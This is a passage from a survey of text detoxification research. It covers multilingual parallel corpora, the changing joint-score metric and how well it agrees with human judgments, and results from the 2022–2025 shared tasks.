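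When BART was trained on about 1,600 of these pairs, the classifier accepted only 45% of its rewrites. Logacheva and colleagues used a different classifier, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, 1,000 pairs may be enough for simple edits to short sentences but too few for the freer changes that many Reddit comments need.

Atwell and colleagues also kept the post or comment to which each comment replied. A program labelled how the comment related to that earlier text and how its own parts related to each other. They gave these labels to DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit conversations. One of the experts compared rewrites of 100 comments by this version and by a version without labels. The version with labels preserved the content better in 48 cases, and the version without them did so in 36. This is modest evidence that context helps.

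### Moving to other languages

*MultiParaDetox*, by Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, adapted the crowdsourcing pipeline to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. Its three steps are to gather toxic texts, translate the task instructions and have native speakers correct them, and adjust the platform's language requirements and tests. The share of sentences that workers could rewrite depended heavily on the source. Workers rewrote 2,122 of 2,700 Ukrainian sentences, which came from a search for tweets containing obscene words, but only 337 of 720 Spanish sentences, many of which came from a hate speech dataset. The Ukrainian data cost $849 in total and the Spanish data $278, so each usable Spanish sentence cost about twice as much.

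Later projects mostly replaced the crowd with a few people whom the researchers knew or hired. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, added German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese, which were native languages of members of the team. With the four earlier languages, this made a corpus of nine languages, each with 400 pairs for training and 600 for testing. The 2025 shared task added 600 test pairs in each of six more languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The teams worked in quite different ways. The details for the first five languages below come from the 2024 paper, and those for the other six from the 2025 overview by Dementieva and colleagues:

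| Language | Who wrote the rewrites | Who checked them | Texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Two native speakers, one per sentence | Native speakers, in a final review | 1,103 of 3,521 |
| Hindi | A researcher and a student, one per sentence | Another speaker and subject experts | 1,007 of 2,328 |
| Amharic | Two university lecturers, one per sentence | Native speakers, in a final review | 1,000 of 2,995 |
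| Arabic | Three PhD-level native speakers | The annotators, by majority vote | 1,181 of 2,100 |
| Chinese | Three native speakers, one per sentence | A different annotator | 1,000 of 1,380 |
| French | One computational linguist | A language model | 600 |
| Italian | Three native speakers, who had to agree | A fourth expert | 600 |
| Hebrew | GPT-4o, with human correction | A second person | 600 |
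| Japanese | One doctoral student | None reported | 600 of 3,488 |
| Hinglish | Two native Hindi speakers, one per sentence | Experts, for 20 sample pairs | 600 |
| Tatar | Two native speakers | Each other | 600 of 1,004 |

A single writer is likely to be consistent, but the rewrites reflect one person's idea of what is rude and how much to soften it. The French linguist wrote everything by hand because early trials with language models had produced biased rewrites. (A model did screen the sentences beforehand, and another graded the results. It rated 96% of them inoffensive.)

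In *DETOXIFY-IT*, the Italian team of De Ruvo, Muti and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the influence of individual taste. One person rewrote 100 texts, then all three annotators discussed them and settled their disagreements. They met again after 300 texts and after 600. The paper reports full agreement on every sentence in the final set, but the annotators reached it through discussion, so it doesn't show how similar their rewrites would have been if they had worked separately.

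In *Towards Safer Hebrew Communication*, Vanetik, Liberov and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite offensive forum comments, and found errors in 38 of a sample of 100 rewrites. The most common error was excessive softening. For example, GPT-4o turned "You're a complete idiot who knows nothing about economics" into "It's best to discuss economic topics in a positive and respectful manner", which the correctors changed to "You don't understand economics." Two people separately corrected the 100 rewrites. Although they started from the same drafts, their versions were identical in only 41 cases, and most of the others were close in meaning. A system's rewrite can therefore differ from the reference without being wrong.

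Models do nearly all the writing for some recent datasets, including *SynthDetoxM*, *LLM in the Loop* and *AraDetox* (2026). *LLM in the Loop* repeats the ParaDetox pipeline with GPT-4o-mini in place of the crowd. *AraDetox* has 84,000 Arabic rewrites, of which people evaluated 2,400.

### Native pairs or translated ones?

Collecting pairs in every language is worthwhile only if they teach a model something that translated English pairs don't. *MultiParaDetox* provided the first evidence that they do. It fine-tuned mBART, a multilingual version of BART, on either native pairs or a translation of ParaDetox. Native pairs raised the joint score from 0.333 to 0.492 in Russian and from 0.309 to 0.511 in Ukrainian, but only from 0.217 to 0.239 in Spanish, which had the fewest pairs. The models trained on translations left more toxicity in place, probably because many insults have no direct English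 equivalent.

The nine-language corpus gave a different result. With 400 training pairs per language, Dementieva and colleagues obtained an average joint score of 0.282 from the human-written pairs and 0.291 from translated English ones, although the human-written pairs did better in five of the nine languages. Both averages were below the delete baseline's 0.302. A few hundred native pairs may be too few for a model like mBART.

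Results for Tatar also cast doubt on the value of very small native sets. Alimova and colleagues fine-tuned their multilingual model on shared-task pairs from one language at a time and tested it on 701 new Tatar pairs. Training on Tatar gave a joint score of 0.560, but training on French gave 0.557. Training on Russian gave only 0.490, although Russian is culturally closer and is the source of many Tatar swear words. The model had already learned to detoxify text in nine languages, so the extra pairs may have changed how it edits text in general more than they taught it about Tatar insults.

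Translation can also produce far more pairs than a few annotators can. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) translated the 3,600 training pairs of the nine-language corpus into each of the six new languages, making 21,600 pairs. Tatoxa was trained on Russian pairs translated into Tatar. A program discarded any pair in which either sentence had drifted too far from the Russian, leaving 38,380 pairs. Tatoxa reached a joint score of 0.680 on the new Tatar pairs, well above the 0.560 from native training data. But part of this advantage may come from how it picks its answers. It generates 180 candidates for each sentence and ranks them with the same kinds of toxicity classifier and similarity model that the evaluation uses.

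De Ruvo and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual detoxification model on 240 native Italian pairs, which arguably improved its rewrites but lowered its joint score from 0.542 to 0.493. The score fell because the toxicity classifier rated the new outputs as more toxic, even though they were closer to the originals and to the human rewrites. The classifier also gave the human rewrites only 0.677 for non-toxicity, below the 0.770 it gave the model's outputs before fine-tuning.

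In one example, a comment opened with "Ma che palle", a vulgar expression of annoyance. The original model deleted the phrase, along with the complaint it expressed. The annotators had written "Ma che noia", roughly "how annoying". The fine-tuned model lost points because it had learned to keep the annoyance, as the annotators did, and wrote "Ma che cavolo", a mild euphemism.

### What the method builds in

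For most of these corpora, researchers chose single short sentences, typically of 5 to 20 words or tokens. Training on them gives a model no examples of insults that build up over a paragraph or depend on the message they reply to.

The corpora also consist mainly of explicit toxicity. Researchers usually find their sentences with classifiers or lists of obscene words, so annotators never see hostility that these tools miss. Vanetik and colleagues left out implicitly offensive comments because their classifier too often applied that label to harmless figures of speech. De Ruvo and colleagues took their Italian tweets from collections about misogyny and hostility towards LGBT people, but removed the most severe tweets and those that were barely toxic. The 701 new Tatar pairs are a partial exception, because annotators rated 43% of them moderately toxic and most of these were indirect, including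 some with racist undertones.

Annotators' habits also vary between languages. Dementieva and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the edits in the nine-language corpus. Deletions made up 60% of the edits in Spanish, 27% in English and 14% in Chinese. A model may therefore learn to delete in one language and paraphrase in another, partly because of who did the rewriting. The 2025 instructions allowed deletion only as a last resort, which may be why just 60 of the 701 new Tatar pairs written under them relied on deletion alone.

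The instructions also had to cover spelling, because Tatar speakers often lack a Tatar keyboard and use similar-looking Russian letters. Annotators for the shared task kept the writer's alphabet, so that the rewrite changed the insult but not the spelling. For texts typed this way in the new pairs, Alimova and colleagues supplied two versions of the rewrite, one in Russian letters and one in correct Tatar spelling.

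Finally, the pipelines discard sentences that are already inoffensive and those that nobody could rewrite. The resulting pairs are cleaner, but if a model is trained only on them, the training data has no examples of sentences it should leave alone or decline to rewrite. A prompt can easily include such examples. The Tatar prompt, for instance, includes a remark about the beautiful day and gives the same sentence as the correct output.

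## How is a rewrite scored, and do the scores agree with people?

Most researchers grade a detoxification system with the joint score J, the product of its scores for non-toxicity, similarity and fluency. Developers can compute J without human raters. The formula has still been a product of these three scores since 2022, but the organisers of the shared tasks have twice changed how they compute all three, so a J of 0.6 can represent different levels of quality in different years.

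### Three versions of the joint score

In these formulas, x is the toxic input, y is the system's output and r is the human reference rewrite. The sum runs over the n test sentences. In 2022, Logacheva and colleagues used

J = (1/n) Σ STA(y) · SIM(x, y) · FL(y).

STA(y) is 1 if a toxicity classifier labels the output non-toxic and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers trained this classifier on one half of the Jigsaw comments, and the classifier that picked the toxic sentences was trained on the other half. SIM(x, y) is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the input x and the output y. FL(y) is 1 if another classifier labels the output as good English. That classifier was trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The formula does not use the reference.

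For the nine languages of the 2024 shared task, Dementieva and colleagues replaced the fluency classifier with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters the output shares with the reference:

J = (1/n) Σ STA(y) · SIM(x, y) · chrF(y, r).

chrF = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. STA became the classifier's probability that the output is non-toxic, instead of a yes-or-no label. The sentence vectors came from LaBSE, a multilingual model.

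In 2025, every part of the formula took the input, the output and the reference into account:

J = (1/n) Σ TOX(x, y, r) · SIM(x, y, r) · FL(x, y, r).

The toxicity score follows two rules. If p is the classifier's probability that a text is non-toxic, then

TOX = 0 if p(y) < p(x), and TOX = 1 if p(y) ≥ p(r).

A rewrite scores zero if it is rated more toxic than the original, and gets the full score if it is rated no more toxic than the human rewrite. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) that this makes the score less dependent on the quirks of one classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly rates a harmless word as toxic, and the human rewriter kept that word. The older formulas would penalise every system that also kept it, but the new rules don't, because the word raises the human rewrite's toxicity rating too.

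The similarity score became a weighted sum,

SIM = 0.4 · cos(x, y) + 0.6 · cos(y, r).

Protasov and colleagues give the reference more weight because a good rewrite may have to differ a lot from the toxic wording. They now score fluency with XCOMET-lite, a compressed version of a model for grading machine translation. Its usual inputs are a foreign sentence, its translation and a reference translation, but here the toxic sentence replaces the foreign one.

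An example shows how much the version matters. Take the comment "your types of examples are idiotic", the rewrite "Your types of examples are not good" and an imagined reference, "your examples are bad". All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration, and each product is in the order toxicity, similarity, fluency:

| Version | The rewrite | The input, returned unchanged |
|---|---|---|
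| 2022 | 1 × 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 | 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 |
| 2024 | 0.96 × 0.85 × 0.55 = 0.45 | 0.02 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.01 |
| 2025 | 1 × 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.79 | 0.5 × 0.89 × 0.75 = 0.33 |

The 0.88 in the bottom row is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.90, assuming a similarity of 0.85 to the input and 0.90 to the reference. The rewrite loses nearly half its score in 2024, mostly because it uses different letters from the reference. The 0.5 for the unchanged input in 2025 is explained below.

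Real scores shift just as much. When the 2025 task reused the test sentences of the nine earlier languages, the average J of their human references rose from 0.608 to 0.854. In Chinese it rose from 0.201 to 0.850. Human judges had given the Chinese references 0.925 in 2024, so the old automatic score was far too low. A reference compared with itself gets a perfect chrF score, so one of the other two scores must have been too low. Most likely, the classifier labeled many of the Chinese references toxic.

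### What readers made of the 2022 systems

Logacheva and colleagues had six readers judge rewrites of 200 ParaDetox sentences. Three of them scored each rewrite 1 or 0 on each of non-toxicity, meaning and fluency. The human J is the share of rewrites that got a 1 on all three criteria. The readers were fairly consistent but far from unanimous, with a Krippendorff's α between 0.64 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

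The automatic and human versions of J hardly correlated at all:

| System | Automatic J | Automatic J, with the readers' score for meaning | Human J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete baseline | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| CondBERT | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| BART, trained on 1,393 checked ParaNMT pairs | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| BART, trained on ParaDetox | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
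| Human reference | 0.66 | – | not judged |

The third column is a recalculation from the published averages. It keeps the automatic scores for non-toxicity and fluency but replaces the cosine similarity with the share of rewrites that the readers judged to have kept the meaning. For CondBERT, this gives 0.98 × 0.25 × 0.82 = 0.20. Multiplying averages is only approximate, but the results are all within about 0.05 of the human J. Nearly all of the disagreement therefore comes from the similarity score.

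Cosine similarity mostly reflects how much of a sentence stayed the same. When CondBERT changed "idiotic" to "very interesting", it left the other five words alone, so the vectors probably remained close even though the opinion was reversed. The delete baseline had the highest similarity of the five systems, 0.93, but readers found that it kept the meaning in only 44.5% of cases. CondBERT, which usually changed the meaning, averaged 0.77. The human references scored the same, although crowd workers had approved their meaning and the researchers had checked the test set again by hand.

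The joint score makes the problem worse because it gives partial credit. A rewrite that reverses the writer's opinion can still get 77% of the credit for meaning, while a human reader gives it none.

This also explains why BART had a higher J than the human references (0.68 against 0.66). The references scored higher on non-toxicity (0.96 against 0.89) and were about as fluent, but BART stayed closer to the original wording and scored 0.86 on similarity. Its higher J is not evidence that it writes better paraphrases than people.

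Later in 2022, *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues) reached similar conclusions from a wider comparison. Across many detoxification models, the correlation between human and automatic scores was weak and depended on the type of model. Automatic scores also became less reliable as the models improved, which is a problem because developers mostly need them to choose between good systems.

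The study did find that chrF and BERTScore, which compares texts using word vectors, could replace human judgment "to some extent". The organisers of the 2024 task cited the study when they adopted chrF.

*ParaDetox* had already shown that this kind of measure can give a high score to text that is still toxic. It reported BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with the reference. Returning the toxic input unchanged scored 53.9 out of 100, while CondBERT scored 42.5. Crowd workers had changed only a word or two in many sentences, so the original was often very close to the reference.

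### Nine languages, twenty systems

The 2024 shared task produced much more evidence. Crowd workers judged rewrites of 100 toxic sentences in each of the nine languages. Protasov and colleagues tested the scores against these judgments, using about 16,600 pairs of input and output from 20 systems. For each language, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between a score and the human judgments. The correlation is 1 if both rank the rewrites in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

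For fluency, chrF's correlation with human ratings was close to zero in Arabic, Chinese, English, German and Ukrainian. This makes sense because a fluent rewrite can use quite different words from the reference. XCOMET did better, but its correlations ranged from moderate in Amharic and Russian to weak in German and Hindi.

In the English results from Dementieva and colleagues, a team that prompted the chatbot Kimi had an automatic J of 0.408, below the delete baseline's 0.447. But human judges gave the team 0.907, the highest English score in the competition, and the baseline 0.470.

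Protasov and colleagues designed the weighted similarity score to measure meaning better than the plain cosine between input and output, but the plain cosine agreed best with people in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi. They suggest that annotators care more about faithfulness to the original than about the style of the reference. A simpler explanation is that the crowd workers never saw the reference. They saw only the toxic sentence and its rewrite and answered whether the two had a similar sense, so the weighted score depends on a text that could not have affected their answers.

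This result seems to contradict the ParaDetox comparison, in which plain cosine similarity did badly. But *ParaDetox* used a different similarity model and compared the average scores of a few systems, while the nine-language study compared individual rewrites. The choice of test data can also change the conclusions, as *Mind the Style Gap* (2025), by Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, found when it tested eight evaluation methods. On a set of 500 examples built to combine large changes of style with errors in content, many similarity measures had no correlation with human judgment unless they took the intended change of style into account. A measure that doesn't may score a change of tone as a loss of meaning. This weakness is easy to miss if most rewrites in a test make small edits.

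For toxicity, the rules that compare input, output and reference agreed with people better than the classifier's plain probability in every language except English. Of the three versions of J that the study compared, the 2024 version had the lowest correlation with human judgments in all nine languages, and the 2025 version had the highest in five. In the other four (Chinese, English, Spanish and Ukrainian), a simpler product did slightly better. It multiplies only XCOMET and the toxicity score, leaving out similarity, probably because XCOMET already reacts to changes in meaning.

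The 2025 formula is therefore an improvement by this test. But the result depends on the questions the crowd workers answered, which were more lenient than those in 2022. To judge toxicity, they picked the more toxic of two texts, so a rewrite that turned a vicious insult into a mild one could get full marks. To judge fluency, they rated each text separately, and a rewrite passed if it was at least as fluent as the original. This was often easy because many originals were badly written posts.

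### What returning the insult unchanged is worth

The duplicate baseline, which copies its input, should score close to zero, and in 2022 it did. Dementieva and colleagues report that in the 2025 automatic scoring it had an average J of 0.475 across the nine languages with training data, compared with 0.685 for the best system.

English allows a comparison across all three versions, although the 2022 test sentences were different:

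| Version | J of the unchanged English input |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.02 |
| 2024 | 0.061 |
| 2025 | 0.353 |

In 2022, the copy scored high for similarity and fluency, but its 0.02 for non-toxicity cancelled out those marks. In 2025, the English copy scored 0.533 for toxicity, 0.892 for similarity and 0.739 for fluency, which multiply to about 0.35.

An unchanged copy of the input is bound to score well on similarity. Its cosine similarity with the input is 1, which earns the full 0.4 for that part of the formula. The other 0.6 is multiplied by the input's similarity to the reference. In English, the copy's similarity score was 0.892, so the input's similarity to the reference must be about 0.82 (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.892). That score was higher than that of any English system that changed the text. Copies usually score well on fluency too. In German, the unchanged posts scored 0.959 on XCOMET,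 higher than any system's rewrites.

Most of the increase comes from the toxicity score. The rule that gives zero applies only if the output is *more* toxic than the input, so it doesn't apply to an exact copy. The rule that gives 1 applies only if the classifier rates the reference at least as toxic as the original. Dementieva and colleagues don't state how an output is scored when neither rule applies. If the score were the classifier's probability that the output is non-toxic, an insult returned unchanged should score very low. Yet the copy's toxicity score was at least 0.516 in all 15 languages.

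One explanation for these figures is that a tie with the input earns half a mark, and the copy earns a full mark whenever the classifier rates the human rewrite as no less toxic than the original. If so, the classifier gave that rating for about 7% of the English sentences and 46% of the Amharic ones, where the copy's toxicity score was 0.73. It would then be of little use in Amharic. This explanation is an inference from the results, but the 2024 human evaluation also awarded half a mark for a tie.

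Under that evaluation's rules, an unchanged insult would score 0.5 for equal toxicity, 1 for the same meaning and 1 for equal fluency, giving a J of 0.5. The organisers didn't include the duplicate baseline in the human evaluation. If they had, it should have beaten the 0.411 scored by the backtranslation baseline, which translates a text into English, detoxifies it and translates it back.

The high score for copying the input unchanged distorts comparisons between systems. In Amharic, the system with the best nine-language average scored 0.446, below the copy's 0.461. In the six languages that were new in 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, given only an instruction to detoxify, averaged 0.484, while the copy averaged 0.482. o3-mini was clearly removing toxicity, since its rewrites had an automatic toxicity score, where higher means less toxic, of at least 0.873 in each of those languages. It lost that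 advantage because its rewrites departed from the originals and references.

A developer who wants a high score therefore has a reason to leave difficult sentences unchanged. Giving no marks for a tie would remove most of this problem, and subtracting the score of an unchanged copy of the input would show how much a system improves on that baseline. Until the scoring changes, a J score from 2025 is hard to interpret without the copy's score for the same language.

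### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades other systems' outputs. For a second ranking in 2025, the organisers tried six general-purpose models as judges. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, on human verdicts from earlier competitions. One version checks whether two texts mean the same thing, and another identifies the more toxic text. For most languages, the fine-tuned model's verdicts matched human verdicts more closely than the general-purpose models' did.

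The organisers found no satisfactory judge of fluency. The correlations with human verdicts were all below 0.35. Fine-tuning failed too, because 11,295 of the 12,279 training examples were positive and the resulting models labelled every rewrite fluent. Low correlations are also to be expected when people approve 92% of the rewrites, since their verdicts vary so little. The organisers therefore kept XCOMET's fluency scores in the judge's ranking. This choice was odd, because in the nine-language study language models matched people's fluency verdicts better than XCOMET did in most languages. Llama 3.3 70B did best in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian.

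The judge's ranking placed several systems above the human references. These are some of the English results:

| Entry | Fluency (XCOMET) | Same meaning (judge) | Less toxic (judge) | J with judge | Automatic J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.904 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.893 | 0.688 |
| MetaDetox, a team that prompted DeepSeek | 0.915 | 0.995 | 0.981 | 0.893 | 0.742 |
| Human references | 0.885 | 0.960 | 0.993 | 0.846 | 0.822 |
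| Duplicate baseline | 0.739 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.370 | 0.353 |

The human-written references and the machine rewrites scored almost the same on toxicity. The references scored 0.035 lower on meaning, which amounts to three or four of the 100 sentences judged. They also scored lower on fluency, but those scores are questionable. XCOMET compares each text with the reference, yet it scored o3-mini's rewrites higher than the references compared with themselves.

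The two ways of measuring meaning also give different results for o3-mini. Its automatic similarity was 0.768, among the lowest in English, and eleven other entries had a higher automatic J, but according to the judge, it almost never changed the meaning. o3-mini may paraphrase more freely, which lowers the cosine similarity without changing the message, or the judge may overlook small changes in meaning.

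A machine can plausibly beat the references, many of which crowd workers wrote quickly for little money. In 2024, human judges also rated some systems above the references, including the Kimi entry in English, by 0.907 to 0.885. But a lead of a few hundredths from this automatic judge is weak evidence that a system's rewrites are better. Protasov and colleagues trained their version of the judge on the outputs of 14 systems and tested it on the outputs of six others. All the systems had rewritten the same sentences, so the toxic originals in the test were also in the training data. The judge may agree with people less on new sentences.

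The problem is more serious in Hebrew. The judge marked only 58% of the human references as keeping the meaning, and their J was 0.528, compared with 0.681 for the best system, even though people had corrected these references specifically to restore lost content. The references may still have drifted from the originals, or the judge may misjudge Hebrew insults. The human verdicts used to train it came from the nine languages of 2024, which didn't include Hebrew, and the organisers had no Hebrew verdicts to test it against.

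### The end of the Perspective API

Many researchers have measured toxicity with the Perspective API, an online service from Jigsaw that scores any text sent to it. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, and its operators won't help users move to a replacement.

Dan and colleagues still listed the service among the usual measuring tools in their 2026 survey. They also criticized fragmented evaluation protocols and called manual judgments "key". Closing the service will add to the fragmentation because nobody will be able to score new systems with it and compare the results with older published scores.

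The shared tasks depend less on Perspective. The French and Italian teams used its scores to select toxic sentences for rewriting, but Dementieva and colleagues graded the systems with their own classifier and released the model and its training data. Anyone can therefore repeat the 2025 automatic scoring, including the generous scores it gives to unchanged insults.

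## What have the shared tasks found?

In a shared task, the organisers release training pairs and then a set of toxic sentences, but withhold the reference rewrites for those sentences. Teams submit their systems' rewrites, and the organisers score them all in the same way. This makes the results easier to compare than those of separate papers, which often use different test sentences and metrics. The first shared task on detoxification was in Russian, in 2022, and larger ones followed in 2024 and 2025.

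### Russian, 2022

The SkoltechNLP lab ran RUSSE-2022 with two Russian companies, MTS and SberDevices. Teams had two weeks to rewrite the test sentences, according to the task's announcement, SkoltechNLP's *Russian Text Detoxification*. Crowd workers had produced the data with the ParaDetox pipeline from posts on Twitter and two Russian networks, Odnoklassniki and Pikabu. It contained 8,622 toxic sentences, including 6,947 for training and 875 for the final test.

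Ten teams took part, and Logacheva and colleagues describe their methods. Besides the duplicate and delete baselines, two baselines were trained. One was ruT5, a Russian version of T5, fine-tuned on the pairs. The other used the language model ruGPT3 unchanged, with a trained sequence of vectors placed before the text instead of a written instruction. Five teams also used ruT5.

In *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing*, Gusev (2022) used one model to label which parts of a sentence to keep, replace or delete and where to insert words, then another to supply the new words. This system had the best style transfer accuracy in the competition, ahead of larger models that generated whole sentences. But that score measures only toxicity, and its automatic version was not very reliable. *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) reports a rank correlation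 of 0.472 between the automatic score and human judgments, which rose to 0.598 with a new classifier.

Some teams optimised directly for the automatic scores. One generated 20 rewrites of each sentence and kept the one with the highest J. Another added artificial sentences to its training data, choosing those that scored best. The organisers also had crowd workers judge the entries. The rules for meaning were fairly strict, so shortening "I want to eat and sleep" to "I want to eat" counted as a failure. The rules for toxicity were looser and allowed sarcasm and covert aggression.

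### Nine languages, 2024

The 2024 competition, TextDetox, was part of PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions at the European conference CLEF. In the first phase, teams had 11,939 training pairs in English and 8,500 in Russian, but none in the seven other languages their systems had to handle. For the final test, the organisers released 400 pairs in every language and asked teams to rewrite 600 new sentences in each.

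The automatic ranking had 31 entries. Crowd workers then judged the 17 whose teams confirmed that they wanted to take part, using 100 sentences per language, and these judgments decided the final ranking. Dementieva and colleagues report both sets of scores in their 2024 overview. These are averages over the nine languages:

| Entry | Method | Automatic J | Human J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | – | 0.608 | 0.851 |
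| SomethingAwful | Llama 3 70B, prompted with ten examples | 0.431 | 0.774 |
| SmurfCat | mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 0.523 | 0.741 |
| VitalyProtasov | mT0-large, fine-tuned | 0.445 | 0.723 |
| Delete baseline | Word lists | 0.302 | 0.560 |
| mT5 baseline | mT5-XL, fine-tuned on 400 pairs per language | 0.315 | 0.541 |
| Backtranslation baseline | Translation into English and back | 0.205 | 0.411 |

The winning team, SomethingAwful, was only sixth in the automatic ranking. It used a version of Llama 3 altered so that it wouldn't refuse to process toxic text. For Amharic, the team used a fine-tuned mT0-XL, a multilingual encoder-decoder.

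SmurfCat, which led the automatic ranking, fine-tuned mT0-XL on real and translated pairs. It then used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. For each test sentence, the system generated several candidates and chose among them with toxicity and similarity models like those behind the automatic score. The organisers warned that some teams had tuned their systems to the public leaderboard. Choosing candidates this way would help SmurfCat on that leaderboard, but its rewrites must have been good by other standards too, since it also came second with human judges.

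The delete baseline scored higher than the fine-tuned mT5 baseline in human evaluation, on average and in six of the nine languages. Like mBART, mT5 apparently needed more than a few hundred training pairs per language.

Human judges rated at least one system above the references in five languages:

| Language | Human references | Best system | Team and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.715 | 0.889 | SomethingAwful, prompted Llama 3 |
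| Arabic | 0.823 | 0.885 | nikita.sushko, fine-tuned mT0-XL |
| Russian | 0.797 | 0.839 | SomethingAwful, prompted Llama 3 |
| Spanish | 0.794 | 0.834 | SomethingAwful, prompted Llama 3 |
| English | 0.885 | 0.907 | cake, prompted Kimi |
| Ukrainian | 0.902 | 0.840 | SmurfCat, fine-tuned mT0-XL |
| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.838 | cake, prompted Kimi |
| Hindi | 0.965 | 0.873 | VitalyProtasov, fine-tuned mT0-large |
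| Amharic | 0.852 | 0.724 | ZhongyuLuo, translation through English |

The English lead is too small to mean much with only 100 sentences per language. The German lead is large, but the German references also had the lowest human score of the nine sets, so the lead reflects weak references as much as Llama 3's performance. Automatic and human scores differed widely for Hindi. It was the only language in which a system beat the references on the automatic score, by 0.355 to 0.298, yet human judges rated the Hindi references higher than those in any other language.

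### Fifteen languages, 2025

The 2025 competition kept the nine languages and added Italian, French, Hebrew, Hinglish, Japanese and Tatar. Teams had 400 training pairs in each of the old languages and none in the new ones. The organisers received 26 entries for the final test. Their baselines were the three simple ones from 2024, SmurfCat's 2024 model, and prompted language models, including GPT-4. The final rankings came from the revised automatic score and an LLM judge, with no new human evaluation.

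Dementieva and colleagues give these average automatic scores in their 2025 overview:

| Entry | Nine languages with training pairs | Six languages without |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.854 | 0.847 |
| ducanhhbtt (GemDetox) | 0.685 | 0.643 |
| MetaDetox | 0.685 | 0.609 |
| sky.Duan | 0.676 | 0.501 |
| adugeen | 0.670 | 0.623 |
| mT0 baseline (SmurfCat's 2024 model) | 0.675 | 0.572 |
| Delete baseline | 0.536 | 0.510 |

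In the nine older languages, the best entry scored only 0.01 higher than the previous year's model. sky.Duan came third, with scores identical to the mT0 baseline's in eight languages and slightly higher in Chinese. Progress was greater in the new languages, where GemDetox beat the baseline by 0.07.

The LLM judge ranked MetaDetox first in the nine languages and adugeen first in the other six, with GemDetox second in both groups. GemDetox was therefore among the best systems by either method, but its overall win depends on the choice of score.

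Adding parts to the mT0 model could also make it worse. Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, marked toxic words with tags and trained the model further, partly on data made by inserting toxic words into template sentences. Their system rewrote any output that a classifier still rated as toxic. It averaged 0.612 in the nine languages, well below the baseline's 0.675. In English, it removed only slightly more toxicity than the baseline (scoring 0.922 against 0.920). But it changed more of the text, lowering similarity from 0.872 to 0.820, and fluency fell from 0.893 to 0.859.

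### The winning Gemma system

*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* describes how Dang and D'Elia of the University of Copenhagen built the winning entry from Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They chose the version with 12 billion parameters because it fitted on a single graphics card and did as well as the 27-billion version in early tests.

They fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each of the model's weight matrices W₀ as it is and learns a correction to it:

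W = W₀ + (α/r)AB.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, A is a d × r matrix and B is r × k. Dang and D'Elia set r to 16. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but A and B together would have only 128,000. They also set α, which controls the size of the correction, to 16, so α/r is 1. In all, they trained about 65 million parameters, 0.55% of the model.

Dang and D'Elia trained the model in three phases, which took about three hours in total. The first covered all 15 languages, using the organisers' 3,600 pairs and machine translations of them. The second used only the languages without human-written pairs. For the third, the model rewrote toxic sentences from another dataset, and they trained it on the outputs that passed their filters. After cleaning, the complete collection had about 18,000 pairs.

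The prompt also includes examples chosen for each sentence. A program converts the toxic sentence into a vector and retrieves the three most similar toxic sentences in the same language, together with their rewrites. The prompt also identifies any words in the sentence that appear on a list of offensive terms. The instructions tell the model to find the toxic parts, work out what the sentence means, rewrite it in neutral words and check the result.

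Dang and D'Elia report how J changed on the development data as they built the system:

| Version | Nine languages with pairs | Six without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, no examples | 0.562 | 0.514 |
| Gemma 4B, with examples | 0.584 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 12B, with examples | 0.643 | 0.585 |
| With step-by-step instructions | 0.650 | 0.592 |
| After the first round of added data | 0.685 | 0.607 |
| After the second round | 0.692 | 0.642 |

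Most of the 0.081 gain that the paper attributes to the examples came from the larger model. That figure compares the small model without examples to the large model with them. At the same model size, the examples raised the score by 0.022 in the nine languages and lowered it by 0.015 in the six. The added data also raised the score, by 0.042 and 0.050 over the two rounds.

The system generates three rewrites and keeps the one with the highest J, which it calculates using the human reference. Teams didn't have the references for the final test, and the paper doesn't explain how the system chose a rewrite there.

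### Weak languages

The best 2025 scores were 0.802 in French and 0.798 in German, but only 0.491 in Amharic and 0.511 in Hinglish. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since the human references also scored lower in Amharic (0.742) and Hinglish (0.781) than in French (0.905) and German (0.936). But the best systems still reached only about 65% of the reference score in Amharic and Hinglish, compared with more than 85% in French and German.

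Dang and D'Elia read 150 of their system's rewrites in each language. About 30% of the Amharic ones were ungrammatical or meaningless. The Amharic score fell slightly during development, from 0.47 to 0.45, while the Hinglish score rose from 0.40 to 0.51. Gemma's original training probably included too little Amharic for it to write the language well. Amharic was one of the languages with human-written training pairs, but a few hundred pairs could not make up for that.

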